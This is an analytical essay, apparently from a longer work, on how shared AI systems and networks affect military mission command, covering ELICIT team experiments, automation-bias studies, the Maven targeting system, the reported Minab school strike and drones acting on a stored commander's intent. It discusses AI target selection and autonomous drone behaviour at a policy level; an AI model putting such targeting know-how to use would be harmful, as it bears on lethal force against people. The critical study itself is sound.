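Much of this evidence comes from interviews, and Singer withheld most of the names. The accounts from the general, the captain and the Marine rest only on what they told him. The Anaconda and Franks cases are better sourced. Hagenbeck and Bello spoke to the *Washington Post*, the mistaken identification comes from a book by the political scientist Stephen Biddle, and the story about Franks comes from Michael Gordon and Bernard Trainor's history of the invasion.

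### The opposite prediction

Advocates of network-centric warfare, which was influential in the Pentagon under Donald Rumsfeld, expected networks to give junior units more freedom. If every unit could see the same picture, neighbouring units could coordinate directly and would need fewer orders from above. Two of the school's theorists, David Alberts and Richard Hayes, proposed an "edge organization", in which knowledge and the right to decide move to the people at the edges. They called it the correct response to the uncertainty of modern operations.

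Researchers have tested part of this idea with a computer game called ELICIT. Seventeen players have to work out who will carry out an invented terrorist attack, what the target is, and where and when it will happen. The software deals out 68 clues in stages, four to each player, so nobody can solve the plot alone.

Leweling and Nissen (2007), in *Hypothesis Testing of Edge Organizations*, compared hierarchies with edge teams in 16 sessions with 68 people, mostly graduate students with military or government service. In the hierarchy, a leader supervised four team leaders, each with three analysts and one question to answer, and analysts could open only their own team's shared screen. In the edge teams, nobody was in charge and everybody could open all four screens. The researchers scored speed and accuracy from 0 to 1. The edge teams scored 0.47 on speed against the hierarchy's 0.33, which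 made them about nine minutes faster in a game that could last an hour. They scored 0.69 on accuracy against 0.66, but this difference was not statistically significant.

A later analysis of the same sessions, Nissen and Leweling's *Knowledge Sharing as a Contingency in the Design of Counterterrorism Organizations* (2010), gave a more complicated result. It separated the sessions in which players could exchange only clues from those in which they could also send one another "postcards" with their best guess at the whole plot.

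| What players exchanged | Team | Speed | Approximate minutes to answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clues and guesses | Edge | 0.47 | 34 | 0.75 |
| Clues and guesses | Hierarchy | 0.25 | 49 | 0.69 |
| Clues only | Edge | 0.45 | 36 | 0.61 |
| Clues only | Hierarchy | 0.47 | 34 | 0.60 |

The edge teams had an advantage only when players shared what they thought the clues meant as well as the clues themselves. This suggests that a common map won't make a flat organization faster unless its members also exchange interpretations. Hill and Niemi draw a similar distinction between knowing what is happening and understanding it.

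The comparison has two weaknesses. In the clues-only sessions, a group of doctoral students played every game as an edge team and a group from special operations and intelligence played every game as a hierarchy, so the effect of the structure can't be separated from differences between the people. The postcard sessions are better on this point, because two groups each played in both forms. But in those sessions, players in the hierarchy could send postcards only to their immediate superior or subordinates, while edge players could send them to anyone. The hierarchy was slow partly because the rules made players pass their guesses through the chain of command. An army that keeps its ranks but lets captains talk freely to their neighbours might do much better.

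Trust also changed the result. In *Trust-Mistrust as a Design Contingency*, Powley and Nissen (2009) used the game with 136 officers and government employees in eight groups. Before play, they told half the groups that their members were able and shared information freely. They warned the others to beware of "moles and free-riders". With trust, the edge teams were faster and more accurate than the hierarchies. With mistrust, the hierarchies were faster, and accuracy was about the same. Structure and trust together explained about a fifth of the variation in speed. The hierarchies were slower with trust than with mistrust, a result that the researchers thought needed replication. Each condition had only two groups, and a few sentences of instructions are a poor substitute for months of serving together. Still, the study supports the U.S. Army's claim that delegation depends on mutual trust,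 and it gives commanders who cannot count on trust a reason to keep control.

Teams that are free to organize themselves can still become centralized. *Phase Space Shifts in Command Structures in Networked Systems*, by Stanton, Walker and Sorensen, used records of the ELICIT game from seven sites in several countries to map who had communicated with whom. At every site, both the hierarchies and the self-organizing "edge" teams worked roughly like a star, with information flowing to a few people in the centre. At five of the seven, the edge teams were more star-like than the hierarchies. Stanton and colleagues attribute this to the task, which has one fixed answer that players find fastest by bringing all the clues together. They suspect that a changing problem with no fixed end, which is much closer to war, would have produced different structures. Manso, who ran the game with software agents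 instead of people, found that more networked forms shared more information, but that an intermediate form called "Coordinated C2" achieved the most for the effort.

ELICIT therefore gives limited support to the claim that flat teams can work faster. It provides little evidence about whether an army with a network will choose to become flatter, which is what Singer and the network-centric school disagreed about. The players could not watch a colleague about to drop a bomb and stop him, and their careers did not depend on the outcome. The generals in Singer's cases could step in this way and had careers at stake, and they used the network to tighten control.

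### Equipment for platoons and equipment for headquarters

Berntsen and colleagues' study of American forces at battalion level and below from 1989 to 1993 suggests that much depends on who gets the equipment. The study covered four technologies: satellite navigation (GPS), secure frequency-hopping radios (SINCGARS), night-vision equipment, and the airborne radar JSTARS, which gave commanders a nearly live picture of enemy positions.

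They treated selected doctrines, technologies and named operations as events. They coded each event −1, 0 or +1 for its effect on mission command in doctrine and again for its effect in practice, and kept a running total for each. If a new navigation device earned +1 in practice and a surveillance system then earned −1, the practice total would be back where it started.

Tactical equipment mostly supported mission command, while network-level systems were associated with weaker trust between levels of command. Berntsen and colleagues think surveillance gave higher headquarters a wider view but risked leaving different levels of command with different understandings of the same situation. They read the 1993 edition of FM 100-5, which gave a new definition of commander's intent, as consistent with an attempt to correct this problem.

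The method is crude because a small nuisance and a serious failure can both count as −1, and the totals depend on which events the researchers selected. They also judged the period by seven principles that the Army wrote down later. But the pattern closely resembles the split that Bloom and colleagues found in factories between problem-solving software and intranets. A platoon leader can use GPS to find his position without asking anyone, while JSTARS shows his superiors where the enemy is. The radios could work either way, because they let units stay in constant contact but also led superiors to expect an answer at any time.

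Drones blur this division, since one video feed can serve both the platoon and the general. Ukraine has gone further than the Americans in Singer's account by using software to analyse the video. In *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management*, Matei and Reed (2025) describe DELTA, a cloud-based command system that serves the whole Ukrainian military. One of its applications, Avengers, detects enemy equipment in thousands of video streams at the same time, and a platform called Vezha helps analysts classify what drones have filmed. Such a system can show a brigade commander a squad's fight and warn the squad about armour in the next ravine. Its use across the military shows that commanders can direct small units from drone video across an entire front, but not how often they do so. Matei and Reed open with an invented scene to illustrate what they want AI to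 do, in which a Ukrainian captain near Bakhmut acts on a single alert while headquarters studies the wider battle.

### What happens when attention is no longer scarce

Singer took some comfort from the limits on generals' time, which eventually force them to hand decisions to subordinates however much they can see. AI weakens this limit. The general who chose the bomb spent two hours on one strike, so he could have handled eight in a sixteen-hour day. If software had watched the compound for him and shown him a two-minute summary, he could have handled 480. The real number would be lower, because hard decisions need thought as well as information, but he could still take over far more of his captains' work. Matei and Reed cite a report that the American targeting system Maven has already cut one kind of satellite image analysis, used to recommend strikes, from 12 hours to less than a minute.

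The general would also depend on what the software selects to show him. Bello complained that commanders neglected whatever lay outside the picture, and a summary leaves out more than a video does. Franks's map was wrong because someone had decided which enemy units were too small to display. A program that condenses thousands of reports has to make the same kind of decision many times an hour, and the general may never learn what it left out.

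Matei and Reed want to use the same technology to protect delegation. They start from research on information overload, which finds that more information improves decisions up to a point and then makes them worse. They argue that good mission command depends on a deliberate imbalance, in which detailed data flows up from the field and short statements of intent come down. Armies have maintained this imbalance by habit, and staffs spend much of their time copying figures from one spreadsheet to another. Matei and Reed propose that AI do this work in two stages.

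Condensation turns raw video, reports and sensor data into an organized database that records, for instance, which vehicles, people and places belong together. Distillation draws from the database only what a particular commander needs. Commanders would begin by naming the three to five questions most important to their decisions. Simple rules could be enough for some, such as whether a bridge has been damaged, while people and machines would work together on harder ones, such as whether the enemy is changing his posture. A battalion commander might receive one message that his main supply route is cut, with a recommendation for another within four hours, instead of 40 reports about collapsed bridges. Matei and Reed expect this to help most when communications are poor, because a short message needs little bandwidth.

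B Company's captain would probably have liked such a system at the blown bridge, because a message about the ford and C Company's position would have told him most of what he lacked. But the same imbalance weakens the proposal, since higher headquarters would have the full picture and the captain would have only the part that a person or program expected him to need. If events took an unexpected turn, he might need something else. Alerts about his own valley would also tell him little about the brigade commander's intent. A recommended route is close to what Shattuck and Woods called giving subordinates a path when they need a destination.

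Matei and Reed acknowledge that greater visibility can tempt leaders "to hover over every tactical decision", and they argue that armies should integrate AI carefully to preserve initiative. They propose measuring how much data comes in, how long the system takes to organize it, how quickly a decision follows and how far commanders trust the output. In a student simulation at West Point that they cite as an example, AI decision aids cut the time from detecting a target to firing at it from 11.0 minutes to 7.7. The four measures would not show whether an army had preserved initiative, because a general who used AI to bypass his colonels and captains might score very well on all of them. An army that wanted to protect delegation would also need to count how often superiors changed a subordinate's decision, and from how many levels above.

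Whether commanders stay out of tactical decisions may depend more on habits and rules than on software. In *Technology-Enabled Mission Command*, Friedman and Garard (2020) argue that the American military still manages its people by industrial-age methods, with rigid procedures and frequent changes of post that undermine trust between commanders and subordinates. Information technology then reinforces the existing central control. They cite nuclear submarines and special operations forces as exceptions, but the captain whom a brigadier directed from Baghdad was in special operations, so that exception is not reliable.

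Friedman and Garard also offer the useful rule that a commander should not get too involved more than one level below his own. They want technology that lets forward commands retrieve data when they need it instead of receiving it automatically. An army could build the rule into its network by showing a platoon's video at company headquarters and sending it higher only if the captain asked for help. However, rescue would be slower when the captain did not know he was in trouble.

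### When the general is right

The case against tactical generals may partly reflect which incidents officers choose to recount. Officers have more reason to describe a general's foolish intervention than one that stopped them from bombing the wrong house, and they are unlikely to mention operations in which the general watched and said nothing. Singer's interviews therefore cannot show what proportion of interventions did harm. They also cannot show that interventions were common, because there is no count of the operations in which senior officers did not intervene.

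Senior commanders are sometimes right to intervene. Singer accepts that armies have lost battles because subordinates misread their orders, and that a general who follows events can change a plan that no longer fits. The captains Shattuck and Woods studied often failed to match their commander's intent, and Guderian's intervention at Sedan prevented a defeat. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* treats centralization and decentralization as two ends of a spectrum, along which commanders should move as the mission requires.

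Even so, habitual intervention can do harm although most of the individual interventions are right. In an invented example, captains make 100 decisions and get 20 of them wrong. A general who reviews every decision corrects 12 of the mistakes but overrules 4 good choices, so 8 more decisions turn out well. If the army loses 10 opportunities while captains wait for his answer, it ends up 2 worse off. If AI shortens the wait so that the army loses only 3 opportunities, it ends up 5 better off. AI could therefore make close control worthwhile in cases where it used to do more harm than good.

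The general could avoid most of the waiting if captains acted without asking and he stepped in only to prevent a serious mistake. The German regulations of 1888 gave battalion commanders roughly this role, and software that flagged a captain heading for C Company's ford would make it easier. The role would still take discipline, because captains whose superiors can always see them and sometimes overrule them may start asking again to be safe.

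The calculation also leaves out Singer's longer-term worry. If the general approves all 100 decisions, the captains gain little experience of deciding alone. His review helps only while the link to his headquarters works. When the enemy jams it, the army must rely on captains with less practice than those in an army that accepted more mistakes in training and earlier operations.

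## How shared AI systems can standardize decisions and execution

A shared AI system can centralize an army's decisions even when no general intervenes. Suppose the captains of B Company and C Company both find a bridge destroyed and ask the same AI decision aid for another way across. The aid has the same map and reports for both, so it recommends the same ford. Both captains are free to ignore the recommendation, but if they both follow it, their companies will converge on the ford, and an enemy who has worked out how the software ranks crossings may have mined it. A better aid would send C Company elsewhere, but it would then be coordinating the two companies, which is the battalion commander's job.

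### One model behind many decisions

Theo Lipsky, a US Army captain who teaches at West Point, describes this problem in an essay for the Modern War Institute. He starts with Leo Tolstoy, who served as an artillery officer at Sevastopol and later portrayed generals as only imagining that they control battles. Tolstoy thought countless small causes decide a battle, and Lipsky concludes that the leaders closest to the ground can understand those causes best. AI seems to offer commanders a way to gather information about all of them in one place. Lipsky has three objections to this idea.

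Lipsky's first objection is that an army using one model throughout relies on a single source of analysis. Each leader who hands his analysis over to the model makes the army a little more centralized, and the army loses the ingenuity of subordinates that mission command is meant to use. The second objection is that models extend familiar patterns and tend to give confident answers even when they lack the information. A model with incomplete reports might fill the gaps and predict an attack that a sergeant can see is not happening. The third is that officers may believe the model over their own eyes because they think of computation as impartial. This tendency to accept a machine's recommendation over one's own contrary evidence is called automation bias.

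The second objection has weakened most. *The Machine Staff* (Richards and Arrington, 2026) describes a 2025 test at Nellis Air Force Base in which an AI system produced courses of action in under a minute, with 97 per cent rated viable. Human planners took about 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their courses of action were rated viable. The vendor had cleaned up the data beforehand, and one operator called the output an "80 percent solution" that still needed experienced planners. But a better model doesn't resolve the first objection, and it makes the third more serious because officers have good reason to defer to it.

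A shared AI model can make fewer errors than separate staffs but raise the risk that they are all wrong at once. Suppose ten battalion staffs each have a 10 per cent chance of misreading an enemy move. If they judge independently, one is wrong on average, the others can warn it, and the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion. If all ten instead accept the reading of a model that is wrong 4 per cent of the time, the average number of mistaken staffs falls to 0.4, but the chance that all ten are wrong rises to 4 per cent. An army that could survive losing a battalion but not a division might be worse off with the more accurate model.

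The risk falls quickly if officers check the model's output against their own evidence. If each of ten staffs independently has an even chance of spotting an error, all ten will miss it only about one time in a thousand. A shared model is therefore most dangerous when officers defer to it or have no independent evidence to compare it with.

In November 2026, Brittain-Hale and Soldaat made a related argument in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*. They combine automation bias with "algorithmic monoculture", in which common systems remove the differences in thinking that help an army recognize deception and surprise. They worry most about the effect on *coup d'œil*, Clausewitz's term for a commander's ability to grasp a confused situation quickly. Officers develop this ability by making judgements, and they get less practice if they always begin with the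 machine's answer. Singer had the same worry about lieutenants whose generals decide for them.

Their third concern is "delegated infopolitik", their term for political choices built into software where commanders cannot see them. One such choice might be how much weight a target ranking gives to civilian risk. Every headquarters that used the ranking would apply that choice, though no commander had made it.

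### How often officers defer to the machine

Brittain-Hale and Soldaat state that people in high-stakes settings accept automated recommendations 60 to 80 per cent of the time, even when the recommendations are demonstrably wrong. In two recent experiments, military personnel deferred far less.

In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin report a May 2025 experiment in which 236 West Point cadets judged whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. After five practice rounds, the cadets did ten more with a limit of 7 or 10 seconds and parts of the aircraft obscured. In most rounds they then received advice from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in training. They compared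 the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022.

In the easier rounds with AI advice, whether the AI was right or wrong, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9 per cent of the time and civilians 9.0 per cent. When the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were about 8 per cent for cadets and 18 per cent for civilians, after adjusting for other differences between the groups. The cadets volunteered, and the civilians took the test three years earlier, so the gap may not be due to military training.

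Both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, and Kahn and colleagues conclude that undue distrust was more common than undue trust. The 45 per cent figure is probably too high, because it seems to include rounds in which the cadet already had the right answer and no reason to change it. The 236 cadets did five easier rounds each, and four of the nine conditions included AI advice, so about 524 of the easier rounds should have included it. Kahn and colleagues count 516, which is close to that total.

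The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the adviser was well tested (8.5 per cent of rounds against 4.6), and it made little difference whether the adviser was human or machine. Giving more weight to an adviser described as well tested is sensible if the description is accurate, but it gives whoever certifies an army's software great influence over everyone who uses it. Kahn and colleagues warn separately that headquarters could instruct staff, through its procedures, to trust a system more than they should. Even operators with no automation bias would have to follow those procedures.

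Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky built a replica of a real targeting aid and tested it with 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments. Their abstract, reprinted by Schneier (2026) in *AI for Military Support*, reports strong "algorithmic aversion" (reluctance to rely on the machine). Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, explains that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers, especially if many civilians were at risk. The gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information. However, the experiments show only what makes people more willing to approve a strike, which may not make their decisions more accurate.

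Studies outside the armed forces have found much more deference. The medical review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a test in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated about 80 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82 and 46 per cent. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* reports that random advice from a robot cut accuracy by about 20 per cent in simulated decisions to use lethal force.

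The radiologists may have deferred more because they had first seen the system get ten cases right. A review that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with erratic ones. An officer who has approved 500 good recommendations is more like those radiologists than like a cadet taking a twelve-minute survey. The 60 to 80 per cent figure is too high as a general rule for soldiers, but the military experiments can't show what happens after months of use.

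The cadet experiment also could not measure errors of omission, in which people miss a problem because the machine did not alert them. Such an error may have contributed to the worst American targeting mistake of 2026.

### How a plan becomes a queue

Commanders who defer to single recommendations can end up following a script when their army runs a whole campaign through one system. The main American case is the Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026) reports that all US combatant commands, the headquarters that run American operations, use Maven to analyse intelligence and operations data. Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* estimates that it has roughly 80,000 users, based on Palantir's claim that the number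 doubles every six months.

Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, was feeding 179 data sources into Maven by 2024. Image-recognition models find possible targets in satellite and drone pictures and mark them with yellow boxes. When a user selects one, the software ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could strike it, taking account of time, distance and fuel. The user can order the strike in the same interface and watch the result. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, adds that commanders can have the system list targets by type and rank them by strategic importance. After an attack, it can use the damage reports to produce a new list within minutes.

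Suppose a commander wants to stop an enemy from firing missiles at a port. His staff turns this objective into a list of launchers, depots and radars, and the software assigns each target a rank, a weapon and a strike time. The officer who approves item 214 can see that it is a depot and that he may lawfully strike it, but he may not be able to see whether destroying it still protects the port. If the enemy has already moved his launchers out of range of the port, the staff can still work through the rest of the list and follow every procedure correctly. The damage reports then record what the strikes destroyed, and the software adds new targets to the list, which could also make the campaign harder to stop.

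The table shows where people could still use their judgement in such a process. It describes a general risk, not what American staffs did in Iran.

| Step | What the software can do | Where judgement can enter | How tempo can squeeze it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| The objective becomes a target list | Find and rank objects of a chosen type | The staff asks which losses would affect the enemy's actions, and what to leave alone | The next list is due, so the staff uses the ranking it has |
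| The list becomes a queue of tasks | Match each target to a weapon and a time | The staff compares alternatives, including no strike | The staff looks only at the top match |
| An officer approves each task | Display the evidence and a recommendation | The officer checks how old the evidence is and what the strike is for | The officer confirms that the item meets the criteria and moves on |
| Damage reports produce a new list | Remove destroyed targets and add others | The commander asks whether he has achieved the objective | The new list arrives before he has asked |

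In *The Triage Trap*, Talbert (2026), an Army Reserve officer and data scientist, argues that the greatest danger arises when software filters the options before an officer sees them. An officer with automation bias sees several options but gives too much weight to the one the software recommends. In a triage trap, he sees only what the software has left in, and can only approve or reject it. In one exercise, a man playing a target left a hotel by a side exit with his head lowered. The AI gave that camera's footage a low priority, and an analyst recognized him only by rewinding it and noticing his uneven walk.

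Talbert wants one person to find a target and another to authorize the strike. He would hide the AI's confidence score until the analyst has recorded a judgement, and make it as easy to question a target as to approve it. He would also require the person authorizing the strike to state in one sentence why the target meets the criteria at that moment. This requirement would do the most to prevent scripted execution if the sentence had to name the purpose of the strike, though after many targets people might start reusing the same wording. Talbert admits that officers could follow such rules mechanically, and he would relax some of them for missile defence, where people have only seconds to act.

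A longer target list can also change what an army tries to do. The law of war permits an army to attack lawful targets but doesn't require it to attack them all. Shereshevsky and his colleague Yuval Shany argue that armies have often held back partly because they lacked the capacity to do more. Shereshevsky gives the example of human analysts who might identify 100 lawful targets in a year, while an AI system could generate 50 a day. He presents this as theory, and it is unclear whether armies in a bitter war would show more restraint without AI.

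### The figure of 13,000

Many accounts of the war credit Maven with 13,000 strikes on Iran in 38 days. The earliest source for the number appears to be CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026), dated 6 April, the 38th day of the war. It lists "Targets Struck: 13,000+" and does not mention AI. Two days later, General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, repeated the number. According to LatestLY, he added that more than 4,000 of the targets had emerged during the fighting.

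Breaking Defense's *'Insatiable appetite' for AI* reports that in May the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, connected the number to Maven. He said the operation had "leveraged" the system to conduct strike missions against "13,000 targets in 38 days". The article's summary referred to airstrikes instead of targets. By August, Lacey (2026) had written in *Humanity's Last Order* that Maven's speed had made it possible to plan and execute over 13,000 strikes. A speaker at a CFR event said that all the strikes had been "conducted with AI assistance". American forces clearly made heavy use of Maven, but the fact sheet does not establish that AI helped choose every target or that the campaign would have been impossible without it.

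The average is about 340 targets a day, or one every four minutes. An earlier CENTCOM fact sheet gave more than 11,000 by 28 March, so the pace fell after the first month. The average pace alone does not rule out careful review. If each target took ten minutes to review, five officers on twelve-hour shifts could handle an average day. But CSIS reports more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. If each had required a four-hour search of old records, that day's list would have needed over 330 officers on the same shifts. Staffs could have done much of this work before the war, though not for targets that appeared during it.

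Maven makes it tempting to assign fewer people to such checks. CSIS quotes an assessment that about 20 people using Maven in exercises performed as well as a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

### The Minab school

On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and its grounds. They killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The site had once belonged to a military base. Klare reports that, according to a preliminary assessment by Central Command, American intelligence maps did not show that the site had been converted to civilian use, and it had been added to an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. However, officials told the *New York Times* in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, and Klare considers AI's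 role unclear.

The Pentagon began its investigation in March and had not released the results when The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* covered a CNN report on the delay. In September, Bloomberg published an account based on information from officials involved in the unreleased review. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, summarizes its findings as flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI. Erfan's title overstates AI's role, because AI was only one of several causes.

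*五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix), adds detail from the American reports. Commercial satellite images from 2018 showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. An American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database. Some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information about possible targets. A Palantir spokesperson replied that the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying gaps in intelligence.

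If these reports are right, people introduced the original error and failed to correct it, and some staff then assumed the data was sound because the software gave no warning. This would be an error of omission, and it would show how a shared system can spread an old mistake, because everyone who consults it sees the same wrong entry. Armies made deadly mistakes with outdated intelligence long before AI, and the reports don't establish whether analysts without Maven would have found the 2019 correction. They also don't establish whether Maven proposed the school as a target.

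### What officials say people decide

American officials insist that people remain in charge. RTÉ reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, said humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot and when. He also said that AI can do in seconds work that took hours or days. Stanley says that a human always analyses the situation and applies context and "legal intent". These statements describe who has the authority to decide, but not how long people spent on each target, how many recommendations officers rejected or what alternatives they saw. When Breaking Defense asked what Maven's users had produced during the war, the Pentagon declined to give specific examples.

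At a congressional hearing in Washington on 16 September 2026, witnesses discussed this gap and warned that human approval may not be enough to secure control, because AI shortens the time available to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Rosen and Anderson-Samways note in *AI Decision Support Systems* that Pentagon Directive 3000.09, the main American policy on autonomous weapons, does not cover software that recommends targets to people.

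The Pentagon launched Agent Network in June 2026. The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* describes AI agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options "within seconds". Palantir and a smaller company, Lumbra, supply technology for it, and the American commands for the Pacific, Latin America and Europe are partners. The department promises rigorous testing and says Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and leaves every decision to commanders.

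That may be true of the final choice, but an agent that searches thousands of reports and presents a few options has already made a selection. Talbert worries about this earlier stage. Three options also offer less choice than they seem to if one system produced them all from the same faulty database.

### The case for shared tools

Mission command depends on shared understanding, and armies have usually had too little of it. A tool that shows B Company the location of C Company reduces *k*, the loss from poor coordination in the simple model of delegation. It may also leave more time for analysis. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, told an interviewer that before such tools his people spent 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. Even a centralized army may use shared software to speed up its junior officers' decisions. Project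 Ploughshares' *The Autonomous Conductor?* reports that Russia's Svod system is meant to help lower echelons respond faster, partly because Russian officers had failed to make timely decisions.

Commanders can also use a model to argue against a plan. A captain could request the best case against the ford, and a general could check which targets on his list no longer serve his objective. Fear of offending him would not affect the model's answer, and checking every target would take few resources. Stanley hopes that people and machines will catch each other's mistakes in this way.

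This reply works better for shared facts than for shared conclusions. The captains need the same information about where everyone is, but they don't need the same view of what the enemy will do. Their agreement is evidence that they are right if they reach that view separately, but if both asked the same model, the battalion commander has only one opinion. A model that challenges its own plan can find faulty reasoning, but it can't supply a correction stored in a database it isn't connected to. It could still flag that an image is many years old, which might have been enough at Minab. The software or the staff's procedures would have to require that check, since a hurried staff may not think to ask for it.

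Using several models would help, provided that a second one is actually used to check the first. Maven's language-model functions had relied on a single supplier, Anthropic, which makes Claude. CSIS reports that the Pentagon fell out with the company in 2026 over limits on Claude's use and has since reached agreements with OpenAI, Google and SpaceX. A senior Pentagon official promised never to depend on one model again. But if an army replaces one model with another everywhere, all its officers will still get advice from the same model.

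To help decide between the two views, an army could give 30 battalion staffs the same mission but different local conditions. Ten staffs would share one model, ten would use a mixture of models and ten would use none. If the defenders of shared tools are right, staffs with the shared model will agree on the facts but choose different plans where conditions differ. If Lipsky is right, their plans will converge even where local evidence favors different ones, and the staffs will make the same mistakes.

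The test should also include planted errors. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) proposes impairing an AI system to see whether its users notice, and gives an example involving military command-and-control operators. Lipsky similarly wants officers to train with models that hallucinate, much as George Marshall gave students bad maps between the world wars. Drills should come after weeks of accurate advice, when deference is likely to be highest, and should include omitted warnings as well as wrong recommendations. For real campaigns, the most useful evidence would be how long officers spent on each approval, what they looked at first, and whether they rejected fewer targets as the queue grew longer.

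## How a machine could be given a commander's intent

American officials say that people made the final decision on every strike in the war on Iran. But a drone can't receive a person's decision while the enemy is jamming its radio link. It can turn back, follow instructions stored before launch, or infer what its commander would want, as B Company's captain had to at the blown bridge. Several American officers and scholars hope for machines that can make that inference.

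### The case for machine subordinates

Jamming is the best argument for machines that can act on a commander's intent. An operator who steers a drone by radio loses it when the link fails, and a drone with a fixed plan is of little use once the enemy has moved. Armies use mission command to deal with lost communications and outdated plans among human troops. A machine that could adapt like a good subordinate would also work without fatigue, could store every order from the brigade downwards, and could train in thousands of simulated battles before its first real one.

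The idea is also more plausible than it was a few years ago. *Mission Command and Artificial Intelligence* (Fazekas, 2023) described AI as fit only for well-defined problems and unable to explain what was happening in a picture, even if it could name the objects. *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* (Nichols, 2026) points out that by August 2026, models had an even chance of completing tasks that take human experts 16 hours.

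*The U.S. Army, Artificial Intelligence, and Mission Command* (Jensen and Kwon, 2025) describes how a soldier would give an autonomous swarm an objective, the purpose behind it, and any limits and preferences. The software would then return an estimate of the chance of success. Jensen and Kwon illustrate the idea with an invented scene from 2028 and report no trial. They say it works only if the swarm and the soldier share "contextual reference points". Officers acquire theirs from map exercises, wargames and visits to old battlefields, so Jensen and Kwon want the Army to record its training as data from which machines can learn. But requiring shared reference points assumes that most of the problem is already solved, because a swarm that shared a soldier's frame of reference could already infer most of what he left unsaid.

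Nichols, a cyber officer in the US Air Force, has more practical experience, but it comes from a hobby. Dozens of AI agents run on six graphics cards and a stack of small computers in his basement. They look for underpriced AI hardware and buy it before resellers can, and they keep working when he is unreachable. He admits that nobody audits the project, that a failure costs him only money, and that his basement is unlike a battlefield. His most useful point is that a unit that wants an AI subordinate able to act alone must carry the model with it, because an agent that depends on a company's distant server stops when the link fails.

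Lacey, a professor at the Marine Corps War College, predicts the largest role for AI. He expects AI to control the decisive early battles of future wars, and he expects any country that keeps people involved in those battles to lose. In his example, a swarm of 10,000 drones loses 1,000 at the first of ten targets, and AI agents reassign the rest within the commander's intent. People would still decide whether to start the war and write the intent beforehand. Lacey relies on a scenario and on company leaders' forecasts of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that does every cognitive task at least as well as people.

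Lacey's version of commander's intent would probably be "tens of thousands of pages long". He argues that it has to be this long because past war plans left many moral judgements to human commanders, and a machine would need them written down. But the US Army wants an intent that soldiers two echelons down can remember. Reading 20,000 pages at two minutes a page would take about 667 hours, or nearly 17 working weeks, so no commander could check the whole document. Lacey calls it "effectively the war plan". A machine that followed it would often be looking up what planners had already decided, which is closer to detailed command than to mission command.

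### Intent as a stored list

Matthew Corbett, an intelligence officer at the Army Cyber Institute, worked through a more modest method in a 2025 article for the Modern War Institute. In the US Army, a commander's intent often includes "key tasks", the things a force must do to reach the desired end state. Corbett builds on these because they are the easiest part of the intent to turn into instructions for a machine.

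In his invented example, a ground unit has to find important enemy weapons and direct artillery at them. Its staff load each drone with a list of those weapons, in order of importance, and with the areas where they expect to find them. Jamming then cuts the drones off from their operators, and each drone does the following:

1. It switches to its stored tasks.
2. It flies to the preset areas in sequence. If the enemy has also jammed satellite navigation, it estimates its position from motion sensors and a map that it builds as it flies.
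3. Its software scans the video for objects on the list.
4. When it finds one, it calculates the object's grid coordinates from its own estimated position.
5. It flies back towards the place where it lost contact, and on towards its operator, until the link returns.
6. It sends the coordinates, and the operator gives it the same intent again or a new one.

The first step is a lost-link rule, which sets what a machine does when it loses contact with its commander. Corbett's drone uses little initiative after that point. It finds its own way and recognizes objects, but people have chosen the areas, the order of the search and what to look for. If a rocket launcher has moved a kilometre outside the last area, the drone will not look for it there. If the drone passes an armoured column heading for its own unit and tanks are not on its search list, it will continue its search. A human scout who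 knew why the unit wanted the information would turn back to warn it. The drone has been given its tasks but not their purpose, so it can only do what a detailed order would have told it to do.

For reconnaissance, that may be enough. The commander knows roughly where the drone will go, engineers can test it on each kind of target, and it brings its findings back to people who decide whether to fire. Corbett thinks the necessary technologies exist but that no single military system combines them. General research has shown that software can extract tasks from written intent, though he found little work on doing this with military orders.

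### Intent as a set of weights

Elise Annett and James Giordano of the National Defense University argue in Breaking Defense's *Synthesized Command & Control* (2026) that human approval of a strike comes too late, because by then the software has already positioned forces and ranked targets. They propose building the commander's intent into the software as constraints and numerical weights that shape every earlier step as well.

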